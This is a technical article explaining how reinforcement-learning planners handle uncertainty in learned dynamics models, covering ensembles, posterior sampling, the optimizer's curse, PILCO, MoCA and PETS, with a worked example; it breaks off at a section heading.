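# Planning Under an Uncertain World Model: Ensembles, Posterior Sampling and the Robustness of Plans

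## Planning with a learned model and what averaging over models means

In model-based reinforcement learning, an agent such as a robot or a game-playing program learns to predict the effects of its actions and uses the predictions to decide what to do. Testing actions in the learned model requires only computation and avoids the delay and possible damage of testing them on a real robot. But the model always contains errors, and a search for the best plan tends to select plans that look good because of those errors. One remedy is to keep several models that all fit the data and judge each plan by its average result across them. Another is to draw one of these models at random, plan as if it were true, and draw again once new data come in.

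### States, actions and dynamics models

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. At time $t$ the environment is in a state $s_t$, for instance the joint angles and speeds of a robot arm. The agent takes an action $a_t$ and receives a numerical reward $r_t$. The environment then moves to a new state with probability $p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$, and these probabilities are called its dynamics. The agent aims for a high return, which is the discounted sum of rewards $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$. The discount factor $\gamma$ (between 0 and 1) makes later rewards count for less.

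A policy $\pi(a\mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Its value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the return the agent can expect if it starts in state $s$ and follows that policy. A state with a low immediate reward still has a high value if it usually leads to rewarding states (Gammelli, Lorenzetti et al., *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, 2026).

The agent rarely knows the dynamics in advance, so it learns a dynamics model, a function that predicts the next state from the current state and action. In the simplest method, the agent runs an initial policy, records the transitions, and adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to minimize the squared difference between predicted and observed next states. Many authors call the result a world model. According to *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026), in reinforcement learning the term means a learned transition function plus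 a reward predictor, but elsewhere in AI its meaning is much broader. When the inputs are images, the model often predicts a compressed internal representation, called the latent state, instead of pixels.

To simulate several steps, the agent feeds the model's prediction back in as the next input. The simulated trajectory is called a rollout, and its length is the horizon. Errors in the predictions are fed back too, so a small error at step one can grow into a large one by step twenty.

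### Planning by sampling

Model predictive control (MPC) uses such a model to choose actions. At every step, the controller measures the current state, searches for the sequence of $H$ actions with the highest predicted return, and executes only the first action. Gammelli and colleagues trace the method to chemical plants in the 1970s, where processes ran slowly enough for the computers of the day to solve an optimisation problem between control inputs. Replanning gives some protection against model error because each new plan starts from the state the system actually reached, but it helps little if the model is wrong in the same direction every time.

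The search itself often uses the cross-entropy method (CEM), which needs no gradients and only has to be able to score a candidate. It starts from a Gaussian distribution over action sequences and repeats four operations:

1. Sample $N$ action sequences from the distribution.
2. Roll each one out in the dynamics model and score it.
3. Keep the $K$ best sequences, the elites.
4. Set the mean and covariance of the distribution to those of the elites:

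$$\mu \leftarrow \frac{1}{K}\sum_{a\in\text{elites}} a,\qquad \Sigma \leftarrow \frac{1}{K}\sum_{a\in\text{elites}} (a-\mu)(a-\mu)^\top$$

*Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) gives pseudocode for this form of CEM, in which the final mean is the plan. *LeWorldModel* (2026), a system that plans from images, uses 300 samples per iteration, 30 elites and 30 iterations, so each plan takes 9,000 rollouts. A common way to save computation is to start the next search from the $H-1$ actions that MPC would otherwise discard, as *Continual Reinforcement Learning by Planning with Online World Models* (2025) does. CEM gets harder to use as the number of action dimensions grows.

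Each of the nine thousand rollouts takes time to compute, and each is also another chance for an error in the model to make a plan look better than it is.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

A dynamics model's prediction of the next state can be uncertain for two reasons, and Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018) built their planner around the distinction in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the system itself, such as sensor noise or gusts of wind. More data improves the estimate of this randomness but does not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from having too little data to determine the dynamics function, and it would vanish with unlimited data. Rolling a die known to be fair involves only aleatoric uncertainty. If the die might be loaded, there is also epistemic uncertainty, which shrinks with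 repeated rolls.

An ensemble, meaning several models trained on the same task from different starting weights or data samples, makes it possible to estimate the two separately. Suppose that each of $E$ neural networks predicts the next value of some quantity as a Gaussian with mean $\mu_e$ and variance $\sigma_e^2$. If $\bar\mu$ is the average of the means, the variance of the combined prediction splits into

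$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{E}\sum_{e}\sigma_e^2}_{\text{aleatoric}}\;+\;\underbrace{\frac{1}{E}\sum_{e}(\mu_e-\bar\mu)^2}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

The right-hand term measures how much the members disagree. If two networks predict means of 1 and 3, each with variance 0.5, the aleatoric part is 0.5 and the epistemic part is 1.

Epistemic uncertainty is the dangerous kind for planning, because a planner with the wrong odds for a gamble can misjudge its expected return. Having the correct odds prevents that error, though the planner can still lose the gamble.

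### Model exploitation

The tendency of a planner to choose plans that look good only because the model is wrong about them is known as model exploitation. It does not require a bad model. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, showed that anyone who ranks options by estimated value and takes the top one should expect disappointment, even if every single estimate is unbiased. The reason is the inequality

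$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_a X_a\big]\;\ge\;\max_a \mathbb{E}[X_a]$$

for any random scores $X_a$. The option with the highest score is likely to be an option whose error was favourable.

When three options are all truly worth 0 and their estimates have standard normal errors, the expected disappointment is 0.85, according to Smith and Winkler's (2007) correction to their original figures. It falls to 0.54 when the true values are separated by 1 and to 0.07 when they are separated by 3, because a clearly better option usually ranks first even without a favourable error. Disappointment also grows with the number of options. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an essay that draws on a standard AI textbook, gives about two standard deviations for 30 options, and the same calculation gives about 2.9 for 300. A sampling planner is therefore vulnerable, because it compares hundreds of candidates,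 many of them nearly tied. The curse is milder than these figures suggest when the candidates are similar, since similar action sequences share most of their errors.

*SAFER* (2026), a paper on autonomous driving, applies the argument to planning with a world model. Let $V(a)$ be the true value of plan $a$ and $\hat V(a)$ the model's estimate. Let $a^*$ be the truly best plan and $\hat a$ the plan with the highest estimate. Since $\hat V(\hat a)\ge \hat V(a^*)$,

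$$V(a^*)-V(\hat a)\;\le\;\big[V(a^*)-\hat V(a^*)\big]+\big[\hat V(\hat a)-V(\hat a)\big]$$

The left side is the regret, the value lost by choosing $\hat a$. If the estimates are unbiased, the first bracket averages to zero, so the model must on average overestimate the chosen plan's value by at least the expected regret. The bound depends only on the model's errors at the best plan and the chosen plan. A model can therefore be accurate on nearly every plan and still fail, and *SAFER* notes that the search typically moves toward plans that the training data do not cover.

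More search can then make plans worse. *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) reports robot-control experiments that increased how hard a sampling planner searched. With a learned scorer, the true return fell on every task except opening a window. With a perfect scorer, it held steady or rose on every task except one with a hopping robot, which suggests that the scorer's errors, not the search, were the main cause. Because the experiments used a learned reward rather than learned dynamics, they support the general mechanism but not any particular figure for dynamics models.

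*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a learned model exploitable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from the true dynamics. This definition does not depend on any search procedure. For finite state and action spaces, the paper proves that, apart from trivial cases, every pair of models that do not rank all policies identically is exploitable if the set of policies is rich enough to vary continuously. This remains true when the set is restricted to near-optimal policies. The theorem shows that oppositely ranked pairs of policies exist, but not how often a planner encounters them.

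The same paper has a more practical result about size. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that $\delta$ is the largest gap (in total variation distance) between the true and the learned next-state probabilities. Then the two models cannot disagree about a pair of policies by more than $\varepsilon$ on both sides as long as the effective horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$ is at most

$$H(\varepsilon,\delta)=\frac{(1+\varepsilon)+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}$$

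With $\varepsilon=1$ and a gap of 1%, the safe horizon is 11 steps. Cutting the gap a hundredfold, to 0.01%, extends the horizon only about ninefold, to 101 steps.

Planners do not always exploit errors in a learned model. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found only small differences between predicted and actual returns on Acrobot Swingup, a simulated task of swinging up a two-link pendulum, over three training runs with ten test episodes each. This result covers only one task, and *Dream-MPC* acknowledges that models of other environments may be less accurate. It also suggests using an ensemble as a further safeguard.

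### Five ways to choose a plan

Let $J(a,\theta)$ be the expected return of plan $a$ if the dynamics model with parameters $\theta$ is correct. This expectation already averages over aleatoric randomness. Given data $\mathcal D$, Bayes' rule assigns each possible model a posterior probability,

$$p(\theta\mid\mathcal D)=\frac{p(\mathcal D\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)}{p(\mathcal D)}$$

where $p(\theta)$ is the prior, the probability assigned before seeing the data. The five rules below differ in what they do with the uncertainty about $\theta$ that is left over.

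Single-model planning ignores it. The agent fits the one model $\hat\theta$ that makes the data most likely and solves

$$\max_a J(a,\hat\theta)$$

Posterior averaging, or marginalising, scores each plan by its mean return over all models. With $K$ models drawn from the posterior, as in the scheme that Gammelli and colleagues describe, this becomes

$$\max_a \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim p(\theta\mid\mathcal D)}\big[J(a,\theta)\big]\;\approx\;\max_a \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}J(a,\theta_k)$$

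The rule averages returns, not predicted states. Suppose half of the models predict that a car on ice will slide left into a wall, and half predict that it will slide right into one. The average predicted position is the middle of the road, so a planner that scored that position would rate the plan as safe even though every model predicts a crash. This is why PETS, the planner of Chua and colleagues, sends each simulated particle through individual ensemble members, a technique they call trajectory sampling.

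Worst-case planning fixes a set $\Theta$ of plausible models and scores each plan by the least favourable one:

$$\max_a \min_{\theta\in\Theta} J(a,\theta)$$

The literature on robust Markov decision processes studies this rule. Once the set of models is fixed, their probabilities don't affect the choice of plan, so a barely plausible model counts as much as a very likely one.

A penalised average takes a middle course. It subtracts $\lambda$ standard deviations of the return across models, with $\lambda\ge 0$ chosen by the designer:

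$$\max_a \Big\{\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[J(a,\theta)\big]-\lambda\,\mathrm{SD}_\theta\big[J(a,\theta)\big]\Big\}$$

Many systems instead apply the penalty at each step, reducing the predicted reward wherever ensemble members disagree. *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2026) lists down-weighting and discarding uncertain predictions as alternatives to penalising them.

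Posterior sampling draws a single model and trusts it for a while:

$$\theta'\sim p(\theta\mid\mathcal D),\qquad \max_a J(a,\theta')$$

After acting, the agent updates the posterior with what it observed and draws a new model from it. The formula has the same form as in single-model planning, but the model is drawn at random and changes over time. The agent picks each plan with probability equal to the posterior probability that the plan is best.

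### A worked example with five models

Suppose five models fit the data equally well, so each has probability 1/5, and the agent has three plans. The table gives the return of each plan under each model.

| Plan | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 0 |
| B | 10 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3.6 | 3.2 |
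| C | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 7.2 | 3.6 |

An agent that happens to have fitted model 1 picks B and expects 10, but B's true expectation is 3.6. This is a small example of model exploitation, since B has the highest entry in the table but the lowest mean. Maximising the average gives C, and maximising the worst case gives A. Maximising the penalised average gives C at first but switches to A once $\lambda$ exceeds 1/3, because C's score of $7.2-3.6\lambda$ then drops below A's score of 6.

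The averaging agent expects 7.2 from plan C, and it gets 7.2 on average if the five probabilities are right. More generally, if $\hat V(a)$ is the true posterior mean of a plan's value, picking the plan with the highest $\hat V$ brings no expected disappointment, because the estimate already accounts for everything in the data that the choice depends on. Smith and Winkler recommend this kind of Bayesian adjustment as the cure for the optimizer's curse. The absence of expected disappointment is the best theoretical argument for marginalising, but it depends on the quality of the posterior.

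An agent that averages over models can still choose a risky plan. Plan C returns 0 under model 5, which has probability 1/5. This is the worst entry in the table, but the agent chooses plan C because the four good outcomes outweigh the bad one. That entry would have to fall below −6 before the average favored plan A. The choice seems reasonable if 0 stands for a slow lap, but if it stands for a crash, the designer should either add a crash penalty to the reward or use a decision rule that depends on more than the mean.

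The penalty also has a flaw, because unusually high returns increase the standard deviation just as unusually low ones do. Suppose a plan D returns 6 under four models and 20 under the fifth. D is never worse than A, but its mean is 8.8 and its standard deviation is 5.6, so any $\lambda$ above 1/2 makes the agent prefer A.

Posterior sampling picks B if it draws model 1, C if it draws models 2 to 4, and A if it draws model 5. On the first try its expected return is

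$$\tfrac15(3.6)+\tfrac35(7.2)+\tfrac15(6)=6.24$$

An agent that knew the true model in advance would get $(10+9+9+9+6)/5=8.6$, which is 1.4 more than averaging over models gets. On the first try, posterior sampling gets 0.96 less than averaging.

In return, the sampling agent gets information, which is useful only if it can try again. Suppose that the task repeats and that the agent observes each return exactly. The averaging agent plays C. If it sees 0, it knows that model 5 is true and switches to A. If it sees 9, models 1 to 4 all remain possible and C still has the highest mean, so the agent keeps playing C and never learns whether B would have returned 10. Averaged over the five models, its return from the second try on is 8.4, which is 0.2 below the ideal. The sampling agent eventually draws model 1, tries B and learns what it returns. Its total expected loss against the ideal is 7.0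 however long the task goes on, while the averaging agent's is 1.4 plus 0.2 for each further try. The sampling agent therefore has the smaller total loss from the 29th try on.

So posterior sampling suits an agent that will face the same dynamics many times and can tolerate some bad attempts. For a single attempt, averaging has the higher expected return by construction. A more careful agent could beat both by working out what it would learn from each plan. After seeing 9, trying B once lowers expected return by 5 but brings a 1-in-4 chance of gaining 1 on every later try, so it is worthwhile if more than 20 tries remain afterwards. Bayes-adaptive planning makes this kind of calculation.

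### Why an ensemble is only a rough posterior

In the example, the agent had the right five models with the right probabilities. For a neural network with many thousands of parameters, computing the exact posterior is infeasible, so most systems use an ensemble instead. Chua and colleagues describe the standard construction, called bootstrapping, which trains each member on $N$ transitions drawn with replacement from a dataset of $N$ transitions. Each member's sample contains about 63% of the distinct transitions. Five members were enough in their experiments. They consider Bayesian inference the principled method, but chose ensembles because they are simpler, need no extra tuning and still give reasonable uncertainty estimates.

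Several things separate such an ensemble from a posterior. Every member gets weight $1/K$, whatever its actual probability. The members also share an architecture, a training procedure and most of their data, so they tend to make the same mistakes. If each member's error in a plan's return has standard deviation $\sigma$, and any two members' errors have correlation $\rho$, then the error of the average has standard deviation

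$$\sigma\sqrt{\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{K}}$$

If each member's error has standard deviation $\sigma$, the error of a five-member average has standard deviation $0.45\sigma$ when the errors are independent and $0.77\sigma$ when their correlation is 0.5. At that correlation, adding more members cannot bring it below $0.71\sigma$. Disagreement among the members reflects only the part of the error that they do not share. Far from the data, the spread of their predictions also depends on how the networks happen to extrapolate, and it need not match a sensible prior. Frauenknecht and colleagues treat disagreement as a good indicator of model error, assuming that the networks have enough capacity to represent the dynamics.

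The posterior also describes the environment that produced the data. If the dynamics change afterwards, for example because a motor wears out or a road freezes, all ensemble members may agree on a prediction that is no longer correct.

Finally, a small ensemble can miss rare possibilities. Even five independent draws from the exact posterior in the example would leave out model 5 about a third of the time ($0.8^5\approx0.33$), and they would miss a possibility with a probability of 1% about 95% of the time. Without model 5, every member of the ensemble predicts a return of 9 for plan C. Since there is no disagreement, a planner would choose plan C whether it used the average, the worst case or a penalty of any size.

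## PILCO: integrating out a Gaussian process model

A small ensemble can miss possibilities because it contains only a few models. PILCO ("probabilistic inference for learning control"; Deisenroth and Rasmussen, 2011) averages over infinitely many dynamics models, using formulas instead of samples. It learned to swing up and balance a real pendulum from 17.5 seconds of interaction. PILCO built on a 1997 method by Schneider that also averaged over model uncertainty but planned on a grid of discrete states, which PILCO does not need.

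It searches for the parameters of a policy, not for a sequence of actions, and it works in a loop:

1. Apply random controls to the system and record the transitions.
2. Fit a Gaussian process to all the transitions recorded so far.
3. Predict the distribution of states at every step up to the horizon under the current policy, and add up the expected costs (negative rewards).
4. Adjust the policy's parameters in the direction that lowers this total. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until it stops falling.
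5. Run the policy once on the real system, add the new transitions to the data, and return to step 2.

The averaging over models happens in step 3.

### Gaussian process dynamics models

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. Its kernel $k(z,z')$ sets how strongly the function's values at two inputs are correlated. In PILCO an input $z=(s,a)$ is a state together with an action, and the function's output is the change in state, $\Delta=s_{t+1}-s_t$. The kernel is

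$$k(z,z')=\alpha^2\exp\Big(-\tfrac12\sum_i\frac{(z_i-z_i')^2}{\ell_i^2}\Big)$$

where $\alpha^2$ is the variance of the function before any data come in. The length-scale $\ell_i$ is roughly the distance along input $i$ over which the function's values stay similar.

For $n$ observed inputs with changes $y$, Bayes' rule gives the posterior exactly. At a new input $z_*$ the function's value is Gaussian, with mean and variance

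$$m(z_*)=k_*^\top(K+\sigma_n^2I)^{-1}y,\qquad v(z_*)=\alpha^2-k_*^\top(K+\sigma_n^2I)^{-1}k_*$$

Here $K$ contains the kernel values between all pairs of training inputs, $k_*$ contains those between $z_*$ and each training input, and $\sigma_n^2$ is the variance of the noise. *PIPPS* (2019), a paper on a later method that uses the same model, attributes $v$ to a lack of data in the region and $\sigma_n^2$ to the noise that the model has learned. In the terms used above, $v$ is epistemic and $\sigma_n^2$ is aleatoric.

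With a single noise-free observation, the formula for $v$ gives a variance of 22% of $\alpha^2$ half a length-scale away, 63% at one length-scale, and almost the full $\alpha^2$ at three. The mean returns to zero over the same distance. In PILCO the Gaussian process predicts the change in state, so far from the data it predicts no change, with a large variance.

PILCO fits a separate Gaussian process to each dimension of the state. It sets the length-scales and variances to the values that make the data most probable. It therefore averages over functions but relies on a single estimate of how smooth they are.

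### Moment matching

Predicting one step from a known state is easy because the prediction is a Gaussian. At the second step, the input is itself uncertain. Passing a Gaussian distribution over inputs through a nonlinear function generally produces a distribution that is not Gaussian and has no exact formula. PILCO computes the exact mean and variance of this distribution and replaces it with a Gaussian that has the same two moments, a method called moment matching. The new Gaussian becomes the input to the next step, and so on to the horizon.

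The calculation is possible because $m(z)$ is a weighted sum of Gaussian-shaped bumps, one centred on each training input, and the average height of such a bump under a Gaussian distribution has a closed form. The variance follows from the law of total variance:

$$\mathrm{Var}[\Delta]=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\mathrm{Var}_f(\Delta\mid z)\big]}_{\text{uncertainty about the dynamics}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_{z}\big[\mathbb{E}_f(\Delta\mid z)\big]}_{\text{uncertainty about the input}}$$

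The first term is the posterior variance $v$, averaged over the places where the system might be, and it represents the epistemic uncertainty. *Gaussian Processes for Data-Efficient Learning in Robotics and Control* (Deisenroth, Fox and Rasmussen, 2015), a longer account of the method, also includes the noise variance in this term. The second term is the spread that would remain if the mean function were exactly right.

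Suppose a one-dimensional state has variance 0.04, the predicted change is twice the state, and $v$ averages 0.09. The second term is $4\times0.04=0.16$, and adding the average of $v$ gives a total variance of 0.25. A planner that used only the mean function would get 0.16. The difference affects later steps, because epistemic uncertainty at one step widens the distribution of inputs at the next.

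PILCO computes the next state's variance by adding the variance of the current state, the variance of the change, and twice their covariance. In the example this gives $0.04+0.25+0.16=0.45$.

Then comes the cost. PILCO uses one that levels off far from the target. In the 2015 version it is

$$c(s)=1-\exp\Big(-\frac{d(s)^2}{2\sigma_c^2}\Big)$$

where $d(s)$ is the distance to the target and $\sigma_c$ sets the width of the low-cost region. Its expected value under a Gaussian also has a closed form. Since every operation from the policy's parameters to the total cost is differentiable, the chain rule gives an exact gradient of the approximate objective. *Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Continuous-State POMDPs* (2016) lists smoother gradients and fewer local optima as an advantage of moment matching over simulated particles.

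A useful side effect of this cost is that PILCO tries uncertain behaviour while it is doing badly and avoids it once it is doing well, as Deisenroth and colleagues point out. With $\sigma_c=1$ and a predicted state 3 units from the target, the expected cost is 0.99 if the prediction is certain, but only 0.82 if it has a standard deviation of 2, because part of the distribution then reaches the target. If the predicted state is at the target, the same increase in uncertainty raises the expected cost from 0 to 0.55. This mechanism is cruder than Bayes-adaptive planning, since the calculation doesn't represent what the agent would learn.

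### Results on the cart-pole and other tasks

The main test was the cart-pole swing-up, in which a motor pushes a cart along a track and the policy has to swing a hanging pendulum upright and balance it. Deisenroth and Rasmussen also tried two harder systems. In each case PILCO started without demonstrations or equations of motion.

| Task | State dimensions | Policy parameters | Trials | Interaction time |
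|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 4 | 305 | at most 10 | about 20 s |
| Cart with double pendulum | 6 | 1,816 | 20–30 | about 60–90 s |
| Unicycle (simulated) | 12 | 28 | about 20 | about 20–30 s |

On the cart-pole, this was at most a tenth of the interaction that any earlier method in the comparison had needed. The unicycle policy stayed upright in about 93% of 1,000 test runs.

The most direct evidence on whether averaging helps comes from a comparison on a simulated cart-pole. Deisenroth and colleagues ran PILCO with the full posterior and with only the posterior mean. Both versions carried forward uncertainty about the starting state. The full version succeeded 94.52% of the time and the mean-only version 0%.

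Part of this large gap is specific to PILCO. Random controls almost never bring the pendulum near the upright position, so the first policies have to extrapolate. The mean-only model then predicts, with no uncertainty, trajectories that end far from the target, where the cost is flat and the gradient vanishes. The full version's predictions are wide enough to overlap the target, which gives the search a direction. Deisenroth and Rasmussen found that PILCO could learn the task even when they shrank the low-cost region to a millionth of a metre. The mean-only version therefore seems to have failed mainly because it could not find any promising plan, rather than because it chose a plan whose predicted cost was too low. It might have done better with a planner that samples action sequences, or with a cost that keeps rising with distance from the target.

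Deisenroth and colleagues also tried replacing moment matching with an approximation that treats the mean function as a straight line around the predicted state. This approximation keeps some model uncertainty but tends to underestimate the variance. It ran five to ten times faster, but success fell from about 95% to about 83% on the cart-pole and from about 95% to about 80% on a double pendulum.

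The computation needed for moment matching grows with the square of the number of training points. The PILCO experiments switched to a sparse approximation of the Gaussian process after 300 points, which is half a minute of data at ten control changes per second.

### What the approximation loses

A single Gaussian cannot represent futures that split into separate groups. In the earlier example of the car on ice, if the two predicted positions are −1 and +1, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the walls are at ±0.8, the true probability of a crash is about 98%. Moment matching gives a Gaussian centred on the middle of the road with a standard deviation of 1.005, which puts the probability at only 43%. This is still far better than scoring only the average position, where the car does not crash.

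Deisenroth and colleagues saw such splits early in training on the double pendulum, but the splits later disappeared. They attribute this to the high expected cost of a wide distribution near the target, which leads the optimiser to policies whose outcomes stay close together. This tendency makes the approximation more accurate for the policies PILCO ends up with, but it may also steer the search away from good policies that reach the target by more than one route.

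PILCO also ignores the correlation between model errors at different times. It averages over the posterior separately at each step, as if the dynamics were drawn again each time, whereas strict posterior averaging keeps one model for the whole of each rollout. Real errors persist, because a model that underestimates friction now will still underestimate it a second later.

Suppose the model's prediction is off by the same unknown amount at every step, with standard deviation $\sigma$. Over the simulated cart-pole's 25-step horizon, the accumulated error has a standard deviation of $25\sigma$. Treating the errors as independent gives $\sqrt{25}\,\sigma=5\sigma$, a fifth of the true figure. An identical error at every step is the extreme case, since errors in a Gaussian process are strongly correlated only between nearby inputs.

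Deisenroth and Rasmussen acknowledge that the shortcut can underestimate model uncertainty, but reply that moment matching usually overestimates uncertainty and that the predictions in their simulations were usually not overconfident. *On Simulation and Trajectory Prediction with Gaussian Process Dynamics* (2019) later presented sampling methods that preserve the correlation between successive steps, but sampling takes a lot of computation. In *The Past Does Matter* (2022), Ridderbusch, Ober-Blöbaum and Goulart showed that earlier work had wrongly assumed successive states to be independent, then looked for approximations that need less computation than sampling.

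PILCO's dynamics model is still in use. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) adopts it with the same kernel and training procedure. Many researchers moved to neural networks for larger problems because, as Chua and colleagues note, Gaussian processes scale poorly with dimension and often model abrupt changes, such as contacts, badly.

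### Moment matching with a neural ensemble

Sharma and Precup (2026), in *Analytic Planning under Uncertainty with Moment Closure*, applied the closed-form approach to neural ensembles. In their method, MoCA, each of $K$ networks predicts the next state as a Gaussian with mean $\mu_k$ and covariance $\Sigma_k$. MoCA replaces the equally weighted mixture of these predictions with a single Gaussian. Its mean $\bar\mu$ is the average of the $\mu_k$, and its covariance $\bar\Sigma$ is the sum of the aleatoric and epistemic parts given earlier for an ensemble, extended to several dimensions. As in PILCO, when the predictions form separate groups, one wide Gaussian replaces them all.

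PILCO carries its Gaussian all the way to the horizon. MoCA looks one step ahead and lets a learned value function $V$ stand for everything after that. It trains the value of each action towards the target

$$y=r+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\mathcal N(\bar\mu,\bar\Sigma)}\big[V(s')\big]$$

Normally this expectation would include a search for the best action in every possible next state, which rules out a closed form. MoCA removes the search by making the value of an action fall off quadratically around a preferred action that a network outputs for each state. The preferred action is therefore the best one, and its value is $V(s)$. The value function is a weighted sum of Gaussian functions, so its expectation comes from the same kind of integral as PILCO's expected cost.

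Sampling would estimate the same expectation by averaging $V$ over a few random next states. The estimate is unbiased, but if only a narrow range of states has high value, most samples miss it and chance can reverse the ranking of two actions.

Sharma and Precup tested MoCA on two simulated tasks, balancing a cart-pole and swinging up a pendulum, with Gaussian noise added to the observations and ten random seeds per method. On the cart-pole, MoCA reached higher returns than two model-free methods and a variant that used only $\bar\mu$, and the gap widened as the noise increased. On the pendulum, they compared MoCA with versions that sampled 4 or 16 next states. Sixteen samples did better than four, but both versions learned more slowly than MoCA and ended with lower returns.

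These experiments are weaker evidence for averaging over models than PILCO's. The mean-only variant discards all of $\bar\Sigma$, including the part that represents noise, and the experiments varied the noise. The results therefore show that carrying predictive variance into the value estimate helps, but they don't isolate the contribution of epistemic uncertainty. The experiments also used Gaussian noise to match the model. Because MoCA averages over the ensemble again at every one-step update, it too treats a persistent model error as new noise at each step.

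Sharma and Precup give operation counts but no running times. With $M$ bumps and $d$ state dimensions, one exact expectation takes on the order of $Md$ operations if the covariances are diagonal, as they were in the experiments. Evaluating $V$ at a single sampled state takes about as many, so the 16-sample version needs roughly sixteen times as many operations at this step. The difference in running time may be much smaller, since graphics processors evaluate samples in parallel and both versions have to run the same ensemble first. With full covariances, the exact calculation takes on the order of $Md^3$ operations, and the number of bumps needed for an accurate value function grows quickly with dimension. The pendulum task used 128 bumps for three observed dimensions, and the cart-pole task used 256 for five.

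## PETS: planning with an ensemble of neural networks

PETS, short for "probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling", replaces PILCO's Gaussian process with an ensemble of neural networks and its moment matching with simulated particles. Neural networks could handle large state spaces and contacts better than Gaussian processes, but they overfitted early in learning, when data are scarce. Chua and colleagues, who introduced PETS in 2018, argued that much of this problem would go away if the planner took the networks' uncertainty into account.

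### Five networks that each output a Gaussian

Given a state and an action, each network outputs a mean and a variance for every dimension of the change in state. Angles enter as their sine and cosine, so that 359° and 1° count as neighbours. Each network has three layers of 500 units (250 for the largest task) and trains on its own bootstrap sample. If $\mu_\theta$ is the predicted next state and $\Sigma_\theta$ the diagonal matrix of variances, training minimises

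$$\sum_{n}\big[\mu_\theta(s_n,a_n)-s_{n+1}\big]^\top\Sigma_\theta^{-1}(s_n,a_n)\big[\mu_\theta(s_n,a_n)-s_{n+1}\big]+\log\det\Sigma_\theta(s_n,a_n)$$

In one dimension, a prediction with error $e$ and variance $\sigma^2$ adds $e^2/\sigma^2+\ln\sigma^2$ to this sum. If the error is 2, this term is 4.0 at a variance of 1 and 3.0 at a variance of 16. Its minimum is 2.4, at a variance of 4, the squared error. The loss therefore penalizes both overconfidence and excessive caution. Dividing by $\sigma^2$ also affects the mean the network learns, because it gives less weight to transitions that are noisy or hard to fit.

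The loss does not constrain each network's predicted variance away from the training data. Chua and colleagues found that the variance occasionally collapsed to zero or grew towards infinity there, which can disrupt planning. They added soft limits to keep it between the lowest and highest variances found on the training data. A Gaussian process doesn't need these limits because its variance rises smoothly to a fixed maximum. Far from the data, PETS relies on disagreement among its five networks to identify unreliable predictions.

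### From the ensemble to an action

PETS has no policy network. Chua and colleagues tried to train one by following gradients through the ensemble, but they did not get an effective algorithm. PETS plans with MPC instead:

1. Apply random actions for one trial and record the transitions.
2. Train the five networks on all the transitions recorded so far.
3. At each time step, sample candidate action sequences from the search distribution of the cross-entropy method.
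4. For each candidate, place 20 particles at the current state. Move every particle forward by drawing its next state from one network's Gaussian, and repeat up to the horizon.
5. Score the candidate by its total predicted reward, averaged over the 20 particles. Refit the search distribution to the best candidates, and repeat steps 3 to 5 for a fixed number of iterations.
6. Execute the first action, record the result and plan again from the new state. When the trial ends, return to step 2.

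The search takes a lot of computation. In *Planning with Expected Free Energy in Learned World Models*, Nuijten and de Vries (2026) ran PETS with 400 candidates per iteration, 40 elites, five iterations and a horizon of 25 steps. With 20 particles per candidate, this requires 40,000 simulated trajectories and a million one-step predictions per action.

An earlier planner by Nagabandi and colleagues used a single network that did not predict variances, and drew all its candidate action sequences at random. To compare search methods separately from the model, Chua and colleagues ran random search and the cross-entropy method on the true simulator of a running robot, with 2,500 candidates each. The cross-entropy method, which used its candidates in five rounds of 500, scored much higher. Part of the advantage of PETS over the earlier planner could therefore come from its use of the cross-entropy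 method rather than its handling of uncertainty.

### Two rules for moving the particles

Step 4 does not specify which network moves a particle. Chua and colleagues tried two rules. Under TS1, each particle draws a new ensemble member at every time step, while under TS∞ it keeps the same member until the horizon.

Suppose an unknown constant drift of either +1 or −1 per step pushes the agent, and half of the ensemble predicts each value. Under TS∞, half of the particles are at +25 after 25 steps and half are at −25, so the standard deviation is 25. Under TS1, each particle takes 25 independent steps of +1 or −1, most of which cancel out, so the standard deviation is only $\sqrt{25}=5$.

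If there is a cliff 20 units away on each side, every TS∞ particle goes over one of them, which is correct because the agent falls whichever way it drifts. Under TS1, only about one particle in 50,000 ends up more than 20 units from the start, so a planner that uses TS1 would treat doing nothing as safe.

TS∞ matches posterior averaging as defined earlier, because the true dynamics stay the same throughout a rollout. TS1 repeats PILCO's shortcut of averaging over models separately at each step. Chua and colleagues saw some merit in this because it stops differences between members from compounding, which limits how far the particles split into separate groups. A later criticism, from work on the Infoprop method, is that TS1 exaggerates the randomness of the environment by turning disagreement between members into new noise at every step.

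With TS∞, the particles' variance at the horizon splits into aleatoric and epistemic parts, as it does for a single ensemble prediction. The epistemic part is the variance of the members' average positions. With 20 particles and five members, each average covers about four particles, so the variance of these averages also includes about a quarter of the aleatoric variance. This makes the epistemic estimate somewhat too high when the environment is noisy.

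PETS does not use this separation, because it needs only the average reward. Chua and colleagues used TS1 for the learning curves they showed. The released code defaults to TS∞, according to a copy of its instructions in Ecosyste.ms' *bartvlaatum/handful-of-trials*.

### The results of 2018

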